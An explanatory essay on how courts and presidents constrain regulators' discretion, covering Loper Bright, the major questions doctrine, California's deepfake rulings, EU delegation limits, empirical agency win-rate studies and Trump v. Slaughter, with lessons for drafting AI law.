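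Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even when the judges would have read it differently. The Court ended this practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Herring fishing companies had objected to a rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their catch, because the statute didn't say whether they had to. The Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still consider the agency's view.

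This didn't abolish discretion. Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a choice to the agency, and *Loper Bright* recognises three ways of doing so:

- Congress can tell the agency to define a term. US wage law, for example, exempts people who provide companionship to the elderly, "as such terms are defined" by the labour secretary.
- It can let the agency fill in the details of a scheme.
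- It can limit the agency with a flexible word, such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

When a statute gives an agency discretion, judges set the outer limits of its power and check that it reasoned sensibly within them, as the Supreme Court did in its 2021 ruling on newspaper ownership. An instruction to act "as the public interest requires" seems to give this kind of discretion. If so, the end of *Chevron* does more harm to a regulator whose power depends on a disputed definition than to one with a flexible mandate. This is nearly the opposite of the assumption that flexible mandates are more vulnerable.

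The fight over net neutrality shows the difference. Net neutrality rules forbid internet providers to block or slow particular websites or to charge them for faster delivery. The Communications Act requires "telecommunications services" to follow "just and reasonable" practices, an open standard that could support such rules, but largely leaves "information services" alone. The FCC classified cable broadband as an information service in 2002, reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that decision in 2017 and restored it in 2024. The federal appeals court in Washington, applying *Chevron*, largely upheld both the 2015 and the 2017 decisions, although they contradicted each other.

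In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out the 2024 version of the FCC's net neutrality rules. *Chevron* had been overruled, so the court looked for the best reading of the statute's definitions and concluded that broadband providers offer an information service. That meant the FCC had no power to apply the "just and reasonable" standard to broadband, so the court did not have to consider what the standard allows.

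An AI regulator could lose in the same way. Suppose Congress let it ban harmful uses of "automated decision systems" in the public interest. A company that sold a chatbot could argue that its product doesn't make decisions, without disputing whether the ban serves the public interest. Congress could reduce this risk by directing the regulator to define the term.

The change can also help people who want regulation. A court's reading now stays until Congress changes the statute, whereas under *Chevron* a new FCC majority could reverse its predecessor every few years. If a court had adopted the opposite reading under *Loper Bright*, net neutrality would have been as hard to remove as it is now to restore.

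The FTC's rule on non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a competitor after they leave, failed for a different reason. In April 2024 the FTC voted to ban nearly all of these clauses as an "unfair method of competition", and it estimated that the ban would affect 30 million workers. In August, two weeks before the ban would have taken effect, a federal judge in Texas set it aside nationwide. The FTC had relied on a section of its 1914 statute that allows it to make rules, but the judge held that this section covered only housekeeping matters, such as the agency's own procedures. The judge also thought the ban was far too broad for the evidence behind it.

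The judge's view of the FTC's power is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's 1973 decision that the agency can write general rules, and a Pennsylvania judge had sided with the FTC only a month earlier. The agency might have won on appeal, but in September 2025, under new leadership, it dropped the case and said it would pursue individual companies instead, beginning with a large pet cremation business.

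The FCC lost over a definition, and the FTC lost over whether it could make rules at all. A drafter could have settled either question in a sentence. Neither agency lost because a court found an open-ended word too vague to enforce. These are two famous cases, though, so they are weak evidence of how often agencies lose.

It has nevertheless become easier to challenge an agency's rule long after its adoption. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a North Dakota truck stop that had opened in 2018 challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees, because the six-year time limit runs from when the rule first hurts the company that sues. A start-up founded in 2035 could therefore challenge an AI rule from 2028. In 2025 the Court ruled that judges in private lawsuits need not follow an agency's interpretation, even if nobody challenged it at the time. Companies can't rely on agency rules as safely as they could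 a decade ago, so they gain less when a regulator turns a standard into a rule.

### Large powers in small words

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court first adopted the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limit power plants' emissions according to the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency decided that the best system included generating less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and sun. Earlier limits under this provision had required plants to run more cleanly, and Congress had several times declined to pass schemes like the EPA's. The Court held, six to three, that Congress had not clearly given the agency the power to change how the country makes its electricity.

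The doctrine has since grown into the most common explanation of why ambitious regulation fails. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) recalls three earlier claims, all of which the Court had rejected, and adds a fourth:

| Words in the statute | Power the government claimed |
|---|---|
| "best system of emission reduction" | To move the country away from coal |
| "safe and healthful working conditions" | To impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million Americans |
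| "waive or modify" | To cancel $430 billion in student loans |
| "regulate … importation" | To set tariffs on any product from any country, at any rate |

The last claim came from President Trump, who had used a 1977 emergency law to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The Court ruled against him six to three on 20 February 2026. Only three of the six, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the statute led to the same result.

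The part of the opinion that all six joined matters more to anyone drafting an AI law. The 1977 emergency law lists nine things the president may do about imports, among them to investigate, block, regulate, compel and prohibit them, but the list doesn't mention tariffs. The government argued that "regulate" covers tariffs, and in everyday speech it might. The Court replied that if "regulate" were that broad, the other eight verbs would be unnecessary. It noted that the government could not point to any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax, and that Congress grants tariff powers clearly and with careful limits when it means to. No earlier president had read the law as granting a tariff power. The Court therefore held that the law doesn't let the president impose tariffs on imports, even though it lets him prohibit them altogether.

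Detailed text around an open-ended word makes a grant of power safer from constitutional attack but also narrower. Such detail saved the agency's power in *Consumers' Research* and limited the president's in *Learning Resources*. If Congress wants an AI regulator to be able to stop the release of a model, it should say so explicitly, because a court may not read that power into the word "regulate" in a list like "test, inspect, fine and regulate."

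Justice Barrett has explained the major questions doctrine with the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter may take them for ice cream, but not to an out-of-town amusement park for two days, even though the parent's words could cover that trip. On this view, the doctrine is mostly common sense about what people mean when they give instructions.

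The major questions doctrine threatens AI regulation under old laws much more than under new ones. If the FTC declared that training any model above a certain size was "unfair", it would be using a phrase from 1938 for a purpose nobody had in mind, with great consequences for the economy, while Congress was debating AI bills and passing few of them. That is close to the pattern in West Virginia v. EPA, and the FTC would very likely lose. A Florida judge has already blocked the FTC's non-compete rule for one employer on major questions grounds.

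A new statute that says a commission may prohibit AI uses and order a company to withdraw a model gives the clear authorization that the major questions doctrine requires. Congress can specify what the regulator may do to a company while leaving open which uses justify it. The argument that an open standard fails the doctrine wrongly treats these as one decision. The doctrine would still matter if the commission later claimed a power quite unlike those in its statute, such as taxing data centers or running a national job guarantee for workers replaced by AI.

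### Companies sue over listed bans too

If Congress itself bans a use of AI, the doctrines above mostly don't apply, because nobody can argue that an agency exceeded its mandate. But a company can still argue that a ban violates free speech, is too vague, or, if a state passed it, is overridden by federal law. California lost on all three grounds in one month.

In 2024 California passed two laws against election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. One of them, AB 2839, set out its ban in the statute, with no regulator to interpret it. It prohibited "materially deceptive" content that was, among other things, "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate". Anyone who received such content could sue the person who posted it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged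 the law in court, as did the satirical site The Babylon Bee and another online humorist.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the state's election deepfake law on 29 August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in protecting them, citing the robocalls that imitated President Biden before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. But the law punished false content that hurt a candidate and not false content that flattered one, so it discriminated by viewpoint. It also treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than everyone else. A law of this kind has to use the least restrictive means available, and the state hadn't shown that fact-checking, public education or ordinary defamation law would fail. Parody was allowed only with a label, which the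 judge observed would "kill the joke" and which would have filled the entire screen in many videos.

The law was also too vague. A fake video in which a candidate promises open borders could help or hurt that candidate, depending on who is watching. When the judge asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris parody that had started the case, the lawyer took no position.

That exchange casts doubt on the idea that a list gives people notice. AB 2839 was written as a ban, but "reasonably likely to harm" is a standard, and there was no agency to issue guidance on what it meant. The EU's ban on manipulative AI also depends on whether harm is "reasonably likely", but the European Commission has published its interpretation.

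Mendez also described bans that might survive. California could forbid false statements about when, where or how to vote, forbid false speech that actually intimidates voters, or let only candidates who suffer harm sue. These options are narrower and closer to rules, so precision helps, but as the judge read the precedents, a law that discriminates by viewpoint is invalid however precisely it is worded.

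The court's order stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against the three plaintiffs but does not mention anyone else, so a cautious campaign that wants to publish a deepfake of its opponent still has to take the law into account.

Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) explains that the second law, AB 2655, would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Elon Musk's company X was among the challengers. Mendez struck the law down on 5 August 2025 because of Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, he declined to rule on the free-speech arguments, which had been the main ones. California appealed in September 2025. The two sides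 filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, according to the *Kohls v. Bonta* page of the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls.

A ban can also survive because of who challenges it or when. Kohls and a state legislator sued over Minnesota's deepfake law in September 2024. The judge refused to block it because Kohls labelled his videos as parody, so the law didn't threaten him, and the legislator had waited more than a year to sue.

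Deepfake bans are an extreme case because they restrict speech itself. Most of the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act concern what a company does to people, and American courts are more tolerant of such laws. When civil liberties groups sued Clearview AI under an Illinois law that requires people's consent to collect their faceprints, the company argued that collecting them from public photographs was protected speech. An Illinois judge let the case proceed in 2021, and Clearview settled the next year.

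It isn't always easy to tell whether a ban restricts speech or conduct. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing, because the law singled out one kind of speaker and one kind of message. Retailers would probably cite that case against a state ban on using personal data to target discounts at individuals. Employers would have a harder time challenging a ban on reading their staff's emotions, because monitoring employees doesn't communicate anything to them.

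Open standards face these objections as well. xAI's suit against Colorado concerned a duty of reasonable care, but the legislature replaced the law before a court ruled on whether such a duty is too vague for AI. If Congress passed a statute pre-empting state AI laws, it would override a state's list of banned uses as well as its standards. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the task force needs a federal statute or a constitutional argument.

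Lists therefore escape the recent rulings against agencies, as their supporters argue, but companies can challenge them on other grounds. For a ban on speech, a list may well be the riskier design, because the legislature has to get the wording right the first time. If a court finds that the wording discriminates by viewpoint, it can strike down the whole ban, as happened in California. A regulator that restricts one deceptive video after a hearing can rely on the facts of that case, and if a court overturns the decision, the regulator keeps its other powers.

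### European limits on delegation

EU law makes it harder than US law does for a legislature to let a regulator choose which uses to ban. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can authorise the European Commission to amend or supplement "non-essential" parts of a law through delegated acts, but they must decide the essential elements themselves. The law has to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power, and it can let either institution block a measure or revoke the power.

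The Court of Justice enforced the distinction in 2012, when it annulled Council rules on when border guards at sea could stop and board ships and where they could take the people on board. The Council had adopted the rules in 2010 through a simplified procedure, and the Parliament sued. The Court held that the rules involved political choices and interfered with people's fundamental rights so much that the full legislature had to make them.

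EU law reserves the essential elements of a law to the legislature, and a decision to ban a use of AI, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, is probably one of them. This helps explain why the AI Act lets the Commission add to parts of the high-risk list by delegated act but not to the prohibitions in Article 5. An EU law that told the Commission to ban whatever AI uses the public interest required would almost certainly fail in court, however the Commission used it. An American court would look for an intelligible principle in the statute and usually find one.

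Separate agencies face a further limit, set by a 1958 ruling on the coal and steel industry. The High Authority, the Commission's predecessor, had let two bodies under Belgian private law run a scheme to even out scrap metal prices. Meroni, an Italian steel company, refused to pay its share. The Court ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under its supervision, but not discretion broad enough to let another body make economic policy.

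The United Kingdom relied on *Meroni* when it challenged the powers of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall). The Court upheld the powers in 2014. ESMA could act only if a threat to the financial system had cross-border effects and national authorities had failed to deal with it. It also had to consult other bodies, and its bans were temporary. The reasoning is much like Kagan's in *Consumers' Research*, where the conditions around a broad power also made it lawful.

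The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission, so *Meroni* doesn't apply to it. If the EU moved AI enforcement to a separate agency, it could let that agency suspend a dangerous system in an emergency on terms like ESMA's, but it could not give the agency a general instruction to serve the public interest, like the FCC's.

European judges are also more lenient toward lists of banned uses. The EU bans the sale of snus, a tobacco placed under the lip, everywhere except Sweden. The manufacturer Swedish Match challenged the ban twice, and the Court upheld it in 2004 and 2018. When lawmakers make political, economic and social choices, the Court asks only whether a measure is manifestly inappropriate to its aim, though it reviews laws that seriously restrict fundamental rights more strictly. A company facing a large fine under the manipulation ban could argue that "significant harm" is too vague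 to justify a penalty, but the Court usually accepts general words if a business could work out their meaning with legal advice. To overturn the ban on reading employees' emotions, a company would probably have to show that the ban was plainly unsuited to protecting them, while California had to show that nothing milder would work.

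## What counts of court cases show

Several researchers have looked beyond famous defeats, such as the one over net neutrality, and counted how often American agencies win and lose in court. The win rates they found vary widely, depending on what they counted.

### Ninety-one cases after *Loper Bright*

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm 2026) covers 91 decisions from the 14 months after *Loper Bright* required judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean. In each one, a lower federal court seriously applied some part of the new approach. Goodwin and Holm counted a case as an agency win whenever the court accepted the agency's reading of its statute, even in the few cases where the rule was then struck down for other reasons. Agencies won 52 of the 91 cases, or 57%.

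The cases were also sorted by how the court reached its answer. In some, an earlier decision had already settled the meaning, and in others the judges thought the words could mean only one thing. In the remaining 67, the court looked for the best reading afresh. In 18 of those, it concluded that Congress had meant to leave the choice to the agency, for instance by using a word like "appropriate".

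| How the court resolved the case | Agency wins | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier precedent settled it | 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
| The text was unambiguous | 4 of 19 | 21% | 9% to 43% |
| Congress had conferred discretion | 16 of 18 | 89% | 67% to 97% |
| Fresh review, no discretion found | 27 of 49 | 55% | 41% to 68% |
| All cases | 52 of 91 | 57% | 47% to 67% |

Goodwin and Holm report 19% for the unambiguous cases, but 4 of 19 is 21%. The last column gives Wilson intervals, a standard estimate of how far a percentage from a small sample could be from the underlying rate. Agencies clearly win more often when a court finds discretion than when it finds the text unambiguous. The size of the difference is very uncertain, since two more losses in the discretion cases would have cut the 89% to 78%.

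Under *Skidmore*, a 1944 precedent, judges may give an agency's reading of a law as much weight as its reasoning deserves. Judges gave the agency's reading some weight in this way in 15 of the 49 cases without discretion, and agencies won 8 of those 15 (53%). Agencies won 19 of the other 34 (56%), so the added weight made no visible difference.

### Compared with what?

The Center for Progressive Reform, which published the study, sees a "significant increase in judicial second-guessing of agencies", because older studies put agencies' win rate under *Chevron* at about 70% or more. The best known is *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017). Barnett and Walker searched for every published federal appeals decision from 2003 to 2013 that mentioned *Chevron*, and found 1,558 agency interpretations in 1,327 opinions. Research assistants recorded nearly forty facts about each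 interpretation, and Barnett and Walker then reviewed every decision.

Agencies won 71.4% of the time overall. When judges applied *Chevron*, agencies won 902 of 1,166, or 77.4%. They won 56.0% under *Skidmore* and 38.5% when the court gave them no deference.

At step one of *Chevron*, a court asked whether the statute clearly answered the question. If it didn't, the court asked at step two whether the agency's answer was reasonable. Agencies won 39.0% of the interpretations that courts resolved at step one and 93.8% (766 of 817) of those that reached step two.

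The 71.4% is probably the fairer figure to set beside the new 57%, because the 91 recent cases must include some in which judges would not have deferred even under *Chevron*. Dividing both sets by whether the court thought the agency had a choice to make shows where the difference comes from:

| | Barnett and Walker, 2003 to 2013 | Goodwin and Holm, after *Loper Bright* |
|---|---|---|
| Court found room for the agency to choose | 766 of 817 (94%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
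| Everything else | 346 of 741 (47%) | 36 of 73 (49%) |
| Total | 1,112 of 1,558 (71%) | 52 of 91 (57%) |

Agencies' win rates within each row have hardly changed. But 52% of the older interpretations fall in the top row, compared with 20% of the recent cases. If courts still found that agencies had a choice as often as they used to, agencies would win about 70% of cases at the recent rates. The comparison is rough, since one study counts interpretations and the other counts cases, but it suggests that *Loper Bright* mostly changed how often courts find that Congress left the agency a choice.

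In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) doubts that *Chevron* raised agencies' win rates. A judge who meant to reject an agency's reading could leave *Chevron* out of the opinion, which would keep the case out of a sample like Barnett and Walker's. So Stiglitz started with about 490,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts, going back to 1875. A language model picked out about 28,000 in which a court had reviewed an agency's reading of a statute. Stiglitz then trained a second model on hundreds of cases labelled by law students to identify whether the agency had won. It scored 0.84 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses.

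In the appeals courts, agencies won 58% of the time over the whole period. The rate was about 60% before 1937, from 1938 to 1983, and under *Chevron*. Stiglitz then compared the years just before and after *Chevron*, in some versions looking only at changes within the same judge and the same agency. In nearly every version, the effect in the appeals courts was too small to matter, meaning less than the five percentage points by which two appeals courts typically differ. Stiglitz suspects that busy courts accept most agency readings regardless of doctrine, and that judges who care about a case can reach the result they want under any doctrine.

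Measured against Stiglitz's average, 57% is no change. The Justice Department takes a similar view. *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg 'Tsunami'* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Lindsay Clayton, a tax litigator at the department, told a conference in January 2026 that agency win rates had held steady at around 60%. Her figure came from a panel remark, not a published count. Still, the department and the Center for Progressive Reform give almost the same current figure, and disagree mainly about earlier win rates.

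### Agencies adjust to the courts

Even a perfect count might miss the effect of a legal change, because agencies choose what to defend. Stiglitz illustrates this with a simple model. An agency picks how boldly to read its statute, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each judge rejects any reading bolder than that judge's limit. If the judges' limits are spread evenly along the scale, a reading at x wins before a share 1 − x of the judges. If that reading is worth x to the agency, the expected gain is x × (1 − x), which is largest at 0.5, where the agency wins half its cases.

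Suppose a doctrine of deference makes every judge accept readings up to 0.2 bolder than before. An agency that changed nothing would win 70% of the time, up from 50%. But its expected gain is now x × (1.2 − x), which is largest at a boldness of 0.6, where it wins 60% of the time. The agency has used half the benefit of deference to adopt a bolder rule, so a count of wins shows only the other half.

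The same arithmetic works in reverse. When the Supreme Court withdrew deference, judges began to review rules that agencies had written while they still expected it. A reading at 0.6 now wins only 40% of the time, but once the agency moves back to 0.5, it wins half its cases again. Win rates from the first year or two after *Loper Bright* may therefore make the lasting damage to agencies look worse than it is.

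The earliest count is the bleakest for agencies. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) covers all 111 appeals court decisions that cited the case in the first six months after the ruling, and the 121 district court decisions that discussed it seriously. Courts fully upheld a new agency rule in only 6 of 37 direct challenges. They upheld agency orders, which include permits and enforcement against particular companies, in 54 of 76 cases, or 71%. The government won 62.8% of the civil cases overall.

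The rate for new rules calls for considerable caution. More than half of the 31 losses were stays or preliminary injunctions, which block a rule while the lawsuit continues. Craig also counts each decision separately, so the Education Department's rule on gender identity in schools appears at least four times. Craig thinks many of the rules would have lost in court even without *Loper Bright*. The gap between rules and orders is still striking, because there was hardly any in Barnett and Walker's data. In that data, agencies won 72.8% of the time when they had made a rule after public comment and 74.7% when they had decided a case through formal proceedings.

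### Challengers choose their fights

Most agency rules never reach a judge. To account for this, *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, starts with all 1,870 "major" rules that agencies issued from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration, then identifies which were challenged in court. Major rules are mostly those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. Opponents had challenged 397 of the rules, about a fifth. Courts had issued at least one opinion on 320 of those, and 49% of the 320 survived intact.

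The 49% loss rate means that about 163 rules lost at least partly in court, which is under 9% of the 1,870. The same data could support a headline that agencies lose half the time or one that major rules nearly always survive.

The challenge rate also varies widely by agency. Opponents filed suits against 18% of the major rules from the Department of Health and Human Services and 76% of those from the EPA. Only 36% of the EPA's challenged rules survived intact, compared with almost three quarters of the FCC's. The EPA's rules impose large costs on industries that can afford to sue, and many of its results were mixed, so its lower rate doesn't show that its lawyers are worse. The EPA's rate rises to 62% if a rule also counts as a win when a court rejected part of it or sent it back to the agency without cancelling it.

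People tend to sue over the government actions they think are easiest to defeat. Brookings' *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court* reported that the government won about 5% of challenges to deregulation during President Trump's first term. That figure covered 19 of at least 143 significant actions, and opponents had presumably left the legally sound ones alone.

Challengers also pick the court. They filed over half of the challenges to the Clinton administration's major rules in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that specialises in agency cases, but only 12% of the challenges to the Trump administration's major rules. Almost 40% of the challenges to the Biden administration's major rules began in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, or in its district courts. A third of the Trump administration's challenged rules faced lawsuits in more than one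 court, up from a tenth under George W. Bush. An agency can win in two of three courts and still lose if the third blocks the rule nationwide.

This kind of selection can hide the effect of a legal change as well as exaggerate it. Barnett and Walker, who have litigated such cases, say that companies often didn't bother to sue while *Chevron* was in force. If *Loper Bright* encourages them to sue more often, some of the new cases will be weak and the agency will win them, which would keep its win rate up even as it spends far more time in court.

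### Who decides that Congress conferred discretion

A court decides whether a statute gives the agency discretion in the same opinion in which it decides who wins. A judge who already finds the agency's position sensible may be more willing to say that Congress left the matter to the agency. Goodwin and Holm admit that it is debatable which statutes confer discretion. They list terms that courts could arguably have read that way but didn't, such as "crime of child abuse" in immigration law. The 89% is probably due in part to judges finding discretion when they already agreed with the agency, so it doesn't mean that an agency with a flexible statute has an 89% chance of winning.

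The finding that a text is "unambiguous" has the same problem. *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), a reply to Goodwin and Holm from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supports *Loper Bright*, objects that the Supreme Court never told judges to ask whether a statute is ambiguous, and that they are supposed to find the best reading either way. If that is right, the 19 "unambiguous" cases are not a separate legal category and may just be the ones in which judges felt surest.

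The foundation mainly argues that a lower win rate is good news. It says that *Chevron* gave agencies an incentive to go beyond their statutes, so a fall from 70% to 57% shows that judges are correcting the excess. It adds that agencies' poor record where the text is clear "proves the point".

The first half is plausible, and Stiglitz's model includes such an incentive. But these studies measure overreach only by whether judges agreed with the agency, so a win rate can't show how much of the fall comes from overreach and how much from judges replacing reasonable readings with their own. The second half doesn't hold up. Agencies also lost most of the cases that courts decided on clear text under *Chevron*, winning 39.0%, which is within the interval for 4 of 19. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation concedes that determined judges could use findings of discretion to bring back something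 like *Chevron*, which gives the foundation's supporters reason to worry about the 16 wins out of 18 and others reason not to rely on them.

### What a drafter can take from this

The most useful finding for somebody writing an AI law is that agencies won almost every time a court accepted that the choice was theirs. This held in 817 interpretations under the old law and, less certainly, in 18 cases under the new. A legislature can't control how a judge will rule, but it can make the grant of discretion clearer. The phrase "as the commission defines that term" grants discretion more clearly than a noun alone. The drafter has to add such language to the words that decide whether the law applies, as well as to the standard. The net neutrality rules failed over whether the law applied.

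The open standard itself doesn't seem to be the weak point. In Barnett and Walker's data, the FCC, which regulates in the public interest, won 82.5% of the time, one of the best records of any agency. But the FCC has decades of precedent behind it, so its record is weaker evidence of how a new regulator would do.

Agencies also win more often when they stick to a position. Barnett and Walker found that agencies won 82.3% of the time with long-standing interpretations and 59.8% of the time with interpretations that contradicted an earlier one. If the gap Craig found between rules and orders lasts, an AI regulator would also have reason to proceed company by company, though everyone else would then learn less about what the law requires.

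Rules on advanced AI would probably attract lawsuits at a rate closer to the EPA's than the health department's, because they would cost a few rich companies a lot of money. If 76% of the regulator's major rules were challenged, as at the EPA, 36% of challenged rules survived intact, and every challenge led to a decision, courts would reject at least part of nearly half of the major rules. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, but it is far from the 57% that a drafter might expect from the newest study.

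None of these studies tests an AI statute or compares closed lists with open standards. The closest comparison they make is between "unambiguous" text and "conferred discretion". They count only disputes over agency actions, so a ban that private citizens enforce, such as California's election deepfake law, would not appear in them however often it lost in court.

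## Who controls a regulator's discretion

Counts of court cases measure whether an agency's decisions survive lawsuits, but not whether they survive a change of officeholder. No court overturned the FTC's order against Rytr, but the agency's new leaders set it aside after about a year. In 2021 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's repeal of the newspaper rule, and it would probably have upheld the earlier decision to keep the rule. For a company that had planned around either decision, a new majority was as disruptive as a court ruling against the agency.

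For most of a century, Congress tried to slow such changes by giving power to commissions whose members the president couldn't freely dismiss. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended that arrangement for most of these commissions.

### The end of the independent commission

The 1914 law that created the FTC gave its five commissioners seven-year terms, allowed no more than three from one party, and let the president remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1935, after Franklin Roosevelt fired the conservative commissioner William Humphrey, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the limit on removal. Congress then copied the design for many other agencies.

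In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the listed faults and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and lost, six to three, at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, and that the FTC uses this power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties. In his view, its commissioners therefore act for the president, who must be able to fire them for any reason. The Court overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the president can now fire the heads of most independent regulatory agencies on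 the same terms.

The opinion left open whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and specialised courts such as the Tax Court are different. The justices answered the question about the Federal Reserve the same day in *Trump v. Cook*. By five votes to four, they upheld the legal protection of Federal Reserve governors and held that the president must give a governor notice and a hearing before removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the history of the national banks of 1791 and 1816, which were also free of presidential control. An AI regulator has no such historical precedent, so Congress probably can't give it the same protection.

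Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which Justices Kagan and Jackson joined, pointed out that Congress and presidents of both parties had been creating such commissions since 1887. She thought the Constitution values stability and impartiality as well as accountability, and that elected officials should decide how to balance them. She also objected, persuasively, that a rule that no party may hold more than three seats means little if the president can fire everyone from the other party. By June 2026, the FTC had two commissioners and no Democrats.

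Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about the consequences. He asked whether Congress would have delegated so much power to these agencies "had it known that the President would come to control them". He answered that it might have, since it also gave broad powers to ordinary departments, but that it "very possibly" would not have. Before 1935, Congress risked enlarging the president's power when it gave power to an agency. The 1935 ruling removed that worry, and large delegations followed.

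Gorsuch also wrote that Congress can delegate a power by simple majority but needs two thirds of both houses to take it back, because a president will veto the bill. A president who controls every agency can also use several of them against the same company. A company out of favour might survive an FCC investigation, he wrote, but then face an FTC rule against one of its long-standing practices, a workplace safety case and a prosecution for a new securities crime. He wanted judges to enforce the limits on delegation more strictly, which most of his colleagues had declined to do a year earlier in *Consumers' Research*.

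### Whose public interest

The president's power over commissioners is an argument against a public-interest standard for AI. The phrase "public interest" doesn't settle hard cases, so commissioners have to decide them. The president can now fire any commissioner who decides in a way the president dislikes, and every commissioner knows it. In practice, the public interest in AI would be whatever the president thinks it is, perhaps including which AI companies deserve to do well.

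The argument overstates how much has changed. Presidents already chose the chairs of these agencies and filled their vacancies, and Sotomayor herself notes that the FTC's priorities shifted with each administration. Humphrey, the commissioner whose name came to stand for independence, was a former congressman who seems to have got the job through party loyalty. The FCC reversed its position on newspapers in 2017 without anyone being fired. The FTC would probably have set aside the Rytr order even if Slaughter and Bedoya had stayed, because Trump's next appointment gave Republicans a majority.

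The president gains speed, as well as control over cases in which his own appointees resist. Before 2026, a commissioner could refuse a White House request they thought improper and stay in office.

### Broadcasters since 2025

The FCC applies the oldest public-interest standard of this kind, so its recent behaviour is the best available test of who controls a regulator's discretion. The test is imperfect because the Communications Act never expressly protected FCC commissioners from removal. In December 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr told a Senate committee that the agency was not formally independent.

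In January 2025, days after becoming chairman of the FCC, Carr revived complaints about how ABC, CBS and NBC had treated the 2024 election campaign. His predecessor had dismissed them the week before, along with a challenge to a Fox station's licence, which Carr did not revive. In July the FCC approved the sale of CBS's parent company, Paramount, to Skydance, a film company. To do so, it had to find that transferring the stations' licences served the public interest. Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS and to have no diversity programmes. Three weeks before the approval, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle a private lawsuit that Trump had brought over a CBS interview with his opponent.

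Gorsuch used the third episode as an example in his concurrence. In September 2025, Carr objected on a podcast to remarks by the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel. He said there would be "additional work" for the FCC if broadcasters didn't act, and that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel's show the same day and brought it back within a week.

These episodes support the argument fairly well. The FCC issued no order about Kimmel, so no court could ask whether its reasons made sense. Skydance volunteered its promises, so it had no reason to challenge them. The pressure came from the companies' need for future approvals, which an official applying an open standard can grant or withhold on many grounds. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce companies into punishing someone's speech, but a broadcaster that wants to rely on that ruling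 has to sue the agency that renews its licences.

On the other hand, all of this happened before *Slaughter*. Carr did not have to be threatened with dismissal, because he agreed with the president, and ABC's quick reversal suggests that the pressure had limits. For AI, the episode is more relevant to a regulator's power to withhold approval than to the president's power to remove regulators. A regulator that must approve each new model would always have this kind of leverage over AI companies, while one that has to bring a case after the fact would have less.

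### Nineteen days without Fable

In June 2026 the US government took an AI model off the market without using any AI statute. On 2 June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. As Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. They were also to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily give the government access to a model for checking up to 30 days before its release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

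Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced Claude models. The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes it to security fears. Both models returned on 1 July.

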